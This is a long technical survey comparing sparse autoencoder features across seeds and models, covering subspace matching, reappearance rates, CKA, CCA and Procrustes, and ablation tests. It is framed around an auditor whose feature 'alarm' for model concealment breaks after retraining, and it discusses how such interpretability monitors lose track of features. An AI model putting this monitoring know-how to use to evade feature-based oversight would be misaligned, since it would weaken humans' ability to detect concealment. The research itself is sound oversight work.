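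Ten of the 14 features remain: $a_1$, $b_1$ and the eight in the plane. Wang and colleagues use this fraction, here 0.71, as their similarity score. The method matches the rotated features but not the split one. Although $a_2$ lies in the span of $b_2$ and $b_3$, neither of them lies in the span of $a_2$, so the method removes all three, along with the absent feature. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.71 keeps all three, because $b_2$ and $b_3$ are each at a distance of 0.707 from the span of $a_2$.

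Matching on codes gives a different result. Suppose the four relations occur on separate inputs. The code of $a_3$ follows a cosine curve on half of the circle and is zero on the other half. No weighted sum of the codes of $b_4$ to $b_7$ has exactly that shape, and the closest one differs from it by about 32% of its length. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the rotated features therefore don't match, which leaves only $a_1$ and $b_1$. The rotated features do match at $\varepsilon = 0.33$. Both runs reconstruct the same vectors, but because codes can't be negative, the codes of one run aren't linear functions of the codes of the other. Studies that apply subspace matching to SAEs should therefore specify whether they used directions or codes.

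To find a simple match that contains a chosen neuron, Wang and colleagues start from the maximum match and delete the other neurons one at a time. After each deletion they rerun the pruning and undo the deletion if the chosen neuron drops out. At $\varepsilon = 0$, each neuron in the maximum match has only one smallest match if no neuron's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others in its network.

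SAE directions don't meet that condition because there are more features than dimensions. In the example's plane, any two features of run A that aren't opposites match any two such features of run B, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 simple matches, none more correct than the others. When $\varepsilon$ is above 0, the number of simple matches can grow exponentially even if all the activation vectors within each network are perpendicular.

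### Near-zero matches in deep networks

Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained each setup from five starting points and averaged the similarity over all pairs of networks. In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in deep networks it was close to zero.

Layers near the input matched better, as did some layers near the output. Wang and colleagues suggested that layers near the input matched better because the data was shared and early filters have few weights, and that layers near the output did because accurate networks must give similar outputs. Even these layers had few small simple matches. They left open whether the networks had learned different things or subspace match was a poor measure.

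Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued that the measure was at fault. His example compares two tiny networks on two inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each network has two hidden neurons that replace negative values with zero. The hidden weights are the same except that the second network flips the sign of its second neuron's input. According to Johnson, both networks output zero for both inputs, although their hidden layers have no match.

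The weights he printed don't produce this result. In the first network, both hidden neurons have the activation vector (1, 0). In the second, the neurons have (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the outputs are not all zero, and three of the four neurons form an exact match.

His point holds with other numbers, though. Suppose one network's two neurons have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs, and the other's have (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If each network adds up its two neurons, both output 1 on every input. But no neuron lies in the span of the other network's neurons, so the maximum match at $\varepsilon = 0$ is empty. The two spans share the line of multiples of (1, 1, 1), which contains the output but none of the neurons.

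Johnson's other argument is weaker. He notes that the hidden layers can have isomorphic spans even when nothing matches, and concludes that we should perhaps treat them as identical. But any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, so by that standard the five-dimensional span of run A would be equivalent to the span of any five independent random directions.

The near-zero scores are therefore hard to interpret. The test is strict, since a neuron with 90% of its squared length inside the other span still fails at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. One failure can also cause others, as happened to $a_2$ after the algorithm removed $b_2$ and $b_3$. Principal angles are less strict because they count partial overlap.

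### How often a feature reappears

Most of the evidence about rotation in language-model SAEs comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k$ = 64, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The runs used different seeds but saw the same billion tokens in the same order. A feature's *reappearance probability* is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

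The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. The table shows the shares by SAE type. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active features per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
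| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

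The L1 penalty gave by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction for its sparsity. This ranking agrees with Paulo and Belrose's rather than with Song and colleagues'. But better reconstruction doesn't always reduce stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features reconstructed as well as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

The unstable share also varied with the layer, model and number of features. With 16,384 features, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10, and from 4.2% at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B to 0.5% at layer 18. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% with 16,384 features to 46.8% with 65,536. (In these results, GPT-2's layer 7 is 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, which differs slightly from the table.) In the main GPT-2 setup, longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

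Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing them and measuring the damage. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance and raised GPT-2's prediction loss only modestly, whereas removing the stable ones did much more harm, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

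Stable and unstable features also had different automatic explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. For example, one unstable feature responded to words that start with "Tor", and one stable feature responded to reflexive pronouns. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

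As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared and unstable ones dominated across a wide range of match thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score well on this network, so checking whether features reappear across seeds can identify a meaningless dictionary that explanation scores would miss.

Unstable features can still be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But the training moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

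### Do unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different choices of direction within a subspace that every run finds. Their first evidence is the *effective rank* of the unstable features, a measure of how many dimensions a group of directions really uses. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the group's directions, and let $p_i$ be $\sigma_i$ divided by their sum. Then

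$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is $r$ when $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The effective rank of unstable features was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the cut-off, compared with 80% to 81% for equally large sets of stable features.

Next, they tested whether this region is the same in every run. They trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable features from their decoder directions and applied it to another run, where it worked almost as well. Its $F_1$ score levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off, compared with roughly 0.2 or less for labelling every feature unstable.

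They also took the leading $r$ dimensions of one run's unstable features, those with the largest singular values, and measured how much of another run's unstable features they capture. If $P_a(r)$ is the projector onto those dimensions in run $a$, and the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable directions in run $s$, the captured share is

$$\frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result was close to what run $s$ achieves with its own leading dimensions, for every $r$.

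This is good evidence that runs place their unstable features in the same broad region, but weaker evidence for rotation. An effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of any direction's squared length. The transfer result would look the same if each run drew its unstable features at random from one shared distribution of directions. With about 1,600 unstable features per run, the two samples would have nearly the same leading dimensions, but no small group in one run would correspond to a small group in the other.

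To show that rotation could produce such results, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in one shared plane. Each activation was a sum of eight features. Across seeds, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The part of the dictionary corresponding to the plane was still more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

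Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25. If a plane contains four evenly spaced features, every direction in it is within 45° of one of them, so every rotated feature would pass the 0.7 threshold, as $a_3$ to $a_6$ do in the seven-feature example. We would expect 0.25 if the other run had a single, randomly placed feature in the plane. The SAEs may have put very few features there, or the learned features may also have pointed partly outside the plane. Rotation makes features look unstable much more easily in larger subspaces. In ten dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 less than 1% of the time.

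Gerasimov and colleagues present rotation as one mechanism that can cause instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. They also note that which features count as stable depends on both the match threshold and the 5% cut-off. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) builds on their result and predicts more broadly that the seed and the regularisation will determine whether runs agree on single directions within these subspaces, but will matter less for agreement on the projectors.

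### Testing small groups directly

A more direct test starts from one feature, finds its group in each run and compares the subspaces those groups span. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They used three seeds of a TopK SAE with 2,048 features on 384-dimensional activations. Five features with a clear biological role had no good match in the other seeds. Four responded to zinc-binding sites, and one to a particular histidine in the active site of kinase enzymes.

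To check for rotation, Jedryszek and Crook collected up to eight features from each seed whose codes correlated most strongly with the original feature's. They then computed the overlap of the groups' spans:

| Groups compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Five zinc and histidine features | 0.13 |
| Features that failed a test of interpretability | 0.23 |
| Features for single amino acids | 0.36 |
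| An artificially rotated group | 1.00 |
| Random eight-dimensional subspaces | 0.02 |

The five features scored above chance but no higher than uninterpretable features, whose median was 0.15, so rotation doesn't seem to explain why the five failed to recur. The amino-acid features, many of which do recur, reached only 0.36, compared with 0.85 when Jedryszek and Crook matched them by direction, so the grouping loses much of the agreement. Jedryszek and Crook tried only one group size and one correlation threshold, and acknowledge that a different grouping might reveal a shared span.

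Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary tend to be more stable, another result that doesn't fit a simple rotation account. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. They measured crowding as a feature's mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. For SAEs with $k$ = 64 on Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time.

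The typical correlation between the codes of matched features was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded features pass the threshold by matching neighbours of their true counterparts. It rules out arbitrary members of a shared subspace as an explanation for the stable features, but provides little evidence about the unstable ones, which Gerasimov and colleagues want to explain.

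The evidence is clearer that runs can divide one important direction in different ways. Transformers produce *massive activations*, a few extremely large values on certain tokens, which often dominate the main direction of variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that independently trained SAEs reconstruct this direction with different features, and that these features can dominate importance rankings.

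This need not be a rotation either. The paper constructs two pairs of features, with each feature at 60° to a direction $v$. Each pair spans a plane that contains $v$, and the two planes are otherwise perpendicular. The planes have an overlap of 0.5, but the maximum match at $\varepsilon = 0$ is empty because the runs share only $v$, which is not a feature in either run.

### Curved structures and the choice of groups

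Bhalla and colleagues offer a reason why matching groups might exist but be hard to find. They call curved structures in the activations, such as the one for days of the week, *manifolds*, and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can cover one:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point on it.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own piece of the manifold, and few are active together.
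- In *dilution*, many overlapping features cover the manifold, and no small group accounts for it.

Subspace matching works best when both runs show capture, because each run then has a compact group that spans the right subspace. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, TopK SAEs came closest to capture at $k$ near 4. Smaller values of $k$ led to shattering, and larger values led to dilution.

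SAEs trained on a real model looked diluted. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and added features one at a time to reconstruct each manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. In the manifold for calendar years, some features were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

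Two groups of features can share a subspace and still have low overlap if each group also spans other dimensions. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with a group that spans six dimensions, and the two spans share only the circle's plane. Their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though both contain the whole plane. One could instead compare each group with the plane itself, but that requires finding the plane without the SAEs, for example from activations on known examples.

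Choosing the groups is also difficult. Features that capture the same manifold may be nearly perpendicular, so similar decoder directions are a poor guide to which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tested five grouping methods on three features each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosines and code correlations failed to separate the three groups.

The measures of joint activity that worked best were the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and a value from an *Ising model*. The model estimates whether two features are active together more or less often than their frequencies and the rest of the dictionary would predict. Strongly negative Ising values are also useful, because features that cover separate pieces of one manifold tend not to be active together.

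These experiments compare SAE designs rather than seeds, so they don't show that different coverings cause the instability between runs. A direct test would be to find such groups separately in each run, pair them across runs by the inputs that activate them, and compare the principal angles between paired groups with those between random groups of the same size.

### What a shared span leaves out

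Even a perfect overlap does not show which directions within a subspace carry meaning. A feature and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1, because a span does not depend on sign. Overlap also cannot detect absorption. In the earlier example, $g$ and $s$ span the same plane as $g$ and the mixture of the two, so the overlap is again 1.

Comparing spans of directions also can't distinguish a split from a composition, because spans don't show which features are active together. Features in a shared plane aren't necessarily interchangeable, as tests that remove features from the network confirm.

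A shared subspace would narrow the search for the old feature, but not identify it, for the auditor whose alarm stopped working after retraining. The auditor could instead attach the alarm to the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace, which doesn't depend on how a run divides the subspace into features. But this alarm couldn't distinguish between the things the subspace represents. In the plane of $e_4$ and $e_5$, every point on the circle has a projection of length 1, so the alarm would go off equally for all of them.

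## Whole-representation similarity scores

Whole-representation similarity scores compare everything two systems compute on the same inputs and return a single number. They don't require matching features in pairs, or choosing groups of features first, as measuring subspace overlap does. Some are older tools from general statistics. Researchers now often use them to compare whole network layers or brain recordings, usually to find out whether two systems hold the same information, regardless of its form.

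### Four ways to compare two tables

Whole-representation similarity scores compare two tables, $X$ and $Y$, that record how two systems respond to the same $T$ inputs. Each table has one row per input and one column per unit. The units can be the coordinates of a layer's activations or the features of an SAE; for SAE features, the entries are codes. The tables may have different numbers of columns. Most scores first *centre* each table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Two SAEs trained on the same layer take the same activations as input, so only their codes or reconstructions are worth comparing.

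*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the spans of the two centred tables. *SVCCA* first reduces each table to its strongest directions of variation, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. *PWCCA* gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

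*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from pairs of inputs. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of the responses to every two inputs, which measures how alike the system makes them. Linear CKA is the cosine between $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ when we read each matrix as one long vector:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top} Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two resulting lists. RSA is equivalent to linear CKA with suitable centring, as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*.

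*Procrustes distance* is what remains after the best rotation of one table onto the other. Reflections also count as rotations here, and columns of zeros fill up the narrower table:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{R^{\top} R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F$$

The singular value decomposition $X^{\top} Y = U \Sigma V^{\top}$ gives the best rotation, $R = UV^{\top}$. If we scale both tables to $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$ beforehand, the squared distance is $2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values in $\Sigma$. We call their sum the *Procrustes similarity*, and it equals the cosine between the two tables after the rotation. Unlike CKA and RSA, this method yields a map, $R$, from one space to the other.

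### What each score ignores

The scores differ mainly in which changes to a table leave them unaffected:

| Change to one table | CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | RSA | Procrustes, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Add a constant to a column | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
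| Rotate all the columns together | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Apply any other invertible linear map | Ignores | Ignores if the first step keeps the same span | Detects | Detects | Detects |

The RSA column is for Euclidean distances between inputs. Wu and colleagues instead measure distance as 1 minus the correlation between the units' responses to two inputs. Rotation can change this distance, because the correlation subtracts each input's average response over the units, and that average depends on the axes.

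CCA ignores more differences between tables than the other scores do, which makes it easy to inflate. If a table has as many linearly independent columns as inputs, the span of its columns contains every possible list of values, so every canonical correlation is 1 regardless of what the other table contains. Wu and colleagues left CCA out of their comparison of brain regions because the recordings had far more measurement points than images. SAE dictionaries are wide enough to have this problem. By the formula for random subspaces, two unrelated tables with 16,384 columns each and 32,768 inputs have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.5.

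*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks and discussed which changes to a representation should leave a similarity score unchanged. One of its tests was to find the corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture trained from different starting weights. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts that CKA passed this test and the CCA scores did not.

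### Rotated codes and split features

If run B's codes are a rotation of run A's, so that $Y = XR$, then $YY^{\top} = XRR^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$ and CKA is exactly 1, even if none of A's features survive the rotation. For example, if 16,384 features have equal energy and are never active together, some rotations mix all of them evenly into every new column. Each new column then has a cosine of only ±0.008 (±$1/\sqrt{16384}$) with each original feature. An SAE could not produce such codes, because many values would be negative and almost none would be zero, but CKA does not measure sign or sparsity.

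A split has the opposite effect. Take one feature with code vector $z$ over the inputs, and let $m$ be the sum of its squared codes. It splits into $k$ children that are never active together and keep the parent's code on their own shares, which have sums of squares $m_1$ to $m_k$. Here $X$ has the single column $z$, and $Y$ has one column per child. Without centring, the parts of the CKA formula are

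$$\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2 = \sum_i m_i^2, \qquad \|X^{\top}X\|_F = m, \qquad \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

The first holds because the dot product of $z$ with child $i$'s codes is $m_i$, and the last because the children's codes have dot products of zero with one another. Therefore

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}{m}$$

In an even split, each $m_i$ is $m/k$ and the score is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two children and 0.32 for ten. The children's codes sum exactly to the parent's, so the second run preserves all the parent's information and adds which child applies. CKA is symmetric, so the score is the same whether a run gained that distinction or lost it.

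We can also score the seven-feature example. Suppose each of its four relations takes up a quarter of the inputs, every activation has length 1, and each run uses the codes that reconstruct best. Without centring, the scores on the codes are:

| Part of the dictionaries | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ (identity) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$, $b_3$ (split) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
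| $a_3$ to $a_6$ and $b_4$ to $b_7$ (rotation) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $a_7$ and nothing (absence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both whole runs | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The CCA score is perfect for the split, because the parent's code is a weighted sum of the children's, but lower for the rotation. In the rotated group, the combination $a_3 - a_4 + a_5 - a_6$ has no counterpart among run B's codes, so CCA loses one of its four correlations. The CKA score is lower for the split but barely drops for the rotation, because that combination holds only 9% of the group's energy. For the whole runs, all three scores fall between 0.71 and 0.74, so neither the overall scores nor their agreement shows how the runs differ.

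### Strong features and good reconstructions

Energy matters even more in real dictionaries. For features that are never active together, CKA weights each one by the square of its energy, Procrustes similarity weights it by its energy, and CCA weights them all equally. Suvorikova and colleagues found that 6 to 11 features held half the energy of their GPT-2 dictionaries. Two runs with 3,072 features each might share eight equally strong features that hold half the energy, while the other 3,064 in each run split the rest equally and have no counterparts. Linear CKA would then be 0.997, Procrustes similarity 0.5 and CCA 0.003.

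Centring reduces this effect for features whose codes barely vary, but not for strong features with variable codes. Anyone who reports CKA on codes should therefore also report it without the strongest features, or after scaling every feature to equal energy.

Comparing reconstructions is even less informative about features. Both SAEs learn to reproduce the same activations, so their outputs are alike whenever training has worked, and a similarity score mostly repeats what explained variance has already measured. If we treat each table as one long vector, a reconstruction whose squared error is at most 10% of the centred activations' squared length lies within 18.4° of the activations. Two such reconstructions are at most 36.9° apart, so their Procrustes similarity is at least 0.8, whichever features the runs used. In the seven-feature example, the rotated groups reconstruct every point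 on the circle exactly and score 1.

### How well the scores separate known families

Wu and colleagues tested the scores on 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method and asked whether each score rated models of one family as more alike than models of different families. Their measure of separation, d′, is the gap between the two average similarities divided by their typical spread:

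| Score | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (optimal transport with equal masses) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity (any linear map from one model to the other) | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that fit a map, separation fell as the map became more flexible. Soft matching, which keeps individual units intact, did better than rotation, which did better than an arbitrary linear map. The same broad order appeared in comparisons of visual cortex regions across people.

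SVCCA may still be a good score. If a convolutional network and a transformer hold the same linearly readable information in different arrangements, a score for information should not separate them. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but leave open whether it or some limitation of the methods explains the result. They also combined all the scores into one network of similarities, which raised d′ to 12.42. That technique relies on each model's neighbours among many other models, so it can't help someone with only two runs.

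### Paired SAE features in different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt to use these scores on SAE features from different language models. They compared decoder directions, so each row of their tables is a feature instead of an input. The models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, which is why they chose scores that ignore rotation. The rows still have to correspond, so a pairing comes first:

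1. Run both models on the same text, and pair each feature with the feature of the other SAE whose codes correlate most strongly with its own.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five top tokens have no keyword in common.
3. Drop pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in matching rows, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
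5. Repeat with random pairings to see what chance produces.

Middle layers were the most similar. SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. So a linear map relates much of the two feature arrangements, but the distances between features differ considerably. Scores were very low when Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with a copy with random weights.

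Correlation shows whether two features are active on the same tokens, one pair at a time. The similarity score tests whether the paired features are also arranged alike in the two models, for example whether features that lie close together in one have partners that lie close together in the other. Well-correlated pairs can still score low; one set with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA of just 0.03. Because the pairing uses activations and the score uses decoder directions, a high score is also partly independent evidence that the pairs are right.

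However, the high scores cover only the pairs that the filters kept, usually about 20% of the total. The choice of filter also affects the score. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, dropping the pairs for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Step 3 also removes the pairs most likely to reveal a split, and Lan and colleagues did not test for splitting or absorption.

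Scores for small groups of features need particular care, because CCA finds some agreement in almost any data with few rows and hundreds of columns. For 24 features related to emotions in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83, but randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.15. For 228 features related to time, SVCCA was 0.59 and shuffled pairs scored 0.05.

Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, Pythia-70m, had an average similarity score of only 0.376 across its layers, compared with 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues trained the two Pythia SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1% of what the public Pythia SAEs received, and suspect that SAEs trained on so little data capture features poorly. The lower score therefore doesn't show that changing the seed matters more than changing the model.

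### Rotations between separately trained networks

If two networks differ only by a rotation of their residual streams, a single Procrustes fit should let an SAE trained on one work on the other. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different network seeds, and described the results in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The post's full title adds that the features are universal only up to an unknown random rotation.

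An SAE trained on one network failed when McCann applied it directly to another network's activations. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and a negative value means that predicting the average activation would have worked better. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit one rotation for each pair of networks at each layer. Without retraining, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the rotated activations. The results were similar for a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences.

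The fitted rotations also looked random. For any rotation, $\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. A random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions should therefore be about $\sqrt{1024}$, or 32.00, from the identity. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99, and the spread of their eigenvalues matched that of random rotations.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this. Before any rotation, the best cosines between the two SAEs' decoder directions averaged 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, so a random rotation of that space should rotate both. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best cosine would then typically be about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same initial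 weights and, because the training text was only 65,536 tokens, moved little from them. The high cosines would then reflect the shared initial weights. Paulo and Belrose suspected the same of a study that used Gemma Scope.

Good reconstruction after rotation is also weak evidence that the *features* agree. On the bracket model, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that lines up the main directions of variation could therefore restore reconstruction even if the features differ. Comparing the codes is a more direct test. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's codes on the two networks rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, and 15% to 51% of features exceeded 0.5, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore recovers many features but far from all, so the title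 of the LessWrong post is too strong.

Evidence from outside SAEs supports the broader point about axes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages, and measured how often a sentence's vector in one model was nearest to its translation's vector in the other. This happened for 0.2% of sentences without a map and 88.7% with a single Procrustes rotation. More flexible maps had lower squared error but retrieved fewer translations, perhaps because they distort the angles that a rotation preserves. CKA is unchanged by rotation, so it could have detected the agreement without a fitted map, but it could not have found the translations.

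Rotation can matter within one training run too. McCann took an SAE from one stage of a Pythia model's training and applied it to activations from another; the two stages were steps 3,000 and 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 before a rotation and 0.73 after it, compared with 0.91 for the SAE on its own stage. The result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and the *Features of SAEs are universal* post calls this comparison the most dubious part of the experiment. Still, after a developer updates a model, an auditor would be wise to fit a rotation before concluding that an old feature has vanished.

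### Same information or same units

These scores suit questions that don't depend on which unit represents what. They can identify which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another before anyone matches features. They can also show whether fine-tuning has rearranged a layer, or whether two SAEs' codes place the same inputs close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) made a comparison similar to the last one, but between different models, measuring how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The overlap was typically higher for SAE codes than for the activations they encode, especially between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. This suggests that SAEs bring out shared structure, but it doesn't show that any feature in one model has a counterpart in the other.

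A score for the whole run is too coarse to track a single rare feature. If the auditor's alarm feature held a thousandth of a dictionary's energy, losing it would barely change CKA. To check whether the new run kept that feature's information, the auditor can fit a weighted sum of the new run's codes to the old alarm's codes on the same text, then test it on held-out text. If the prediction works, the new dictionary still contains the information, even if several features now share it. If it fails, the auditor can try to predict the old alarm's codes from the updated model's activations instead. If that works, the new SAE dropped something the model still represents. If that fails too, the model may have changed, or may now represent the same thing in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

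## Comparing what features do when removed

Even if the auditor can predict the old alarm's codes from the new run's codes, removing the new features may not affect the network in the same way as removing the old ones. This matters if the auditor wants to edit the model as well as monitor it, for example by removing the feature that is active when the model conceals something. The strictest way to compare two features is to remove each one separately and check whether the network's output changes in the same way.

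### The output test

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies this comparison to pairs of features from SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. Its author, Karl Li, calls it the *output test*:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its output.
2. Subtract one feature's contribution from the activations, run the later layers and record how the output changes.
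3. Go back to the original activations and do the same with the matched feature from the other SAE, using that feature's own codes.
4. Compare the two changes.

Everything else in the activations stays in place, including whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

Let $\delta_A(x)$ be the change in the output on input $x$ after removing run A's feature, and $\delta_B(x)$ the change after removing its match in run B. The *output error* is the effect error defined earlier:

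$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum_x \|\delta_B(x) - \delta_A(x)\|^2}{\sum_x \|\delta_A(x)\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. The result can depend on which feature comes first. If one feature's effect is exactly half the other's, the error is 0.25 when the stronger feature comes first and 1 when the weaker one does.

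The output test takes a lot of compute because it runs the later layers again for every feature. The *layer error* takes less compute and compares the two contributions at the layer where the SAEs were trained. It is the contribution error from earlier, which Karl Li writes as $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the direction cosine, $\rho$ the code cosine and $r$ the size of the match's codes relative to the first feature's. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If $c\rho$ is below 0.866, the layer error is therefore above 0.25 whatever the value of $r$.

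### How many matches pass

Karl Li ran the test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into one vector per patch. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and SigLIP on images paired with text. Each of the three settings had five ReLU SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Karl Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used one-to-one matching on decoder directions to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The scores come from 500 images not used to train the SAEs.

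| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
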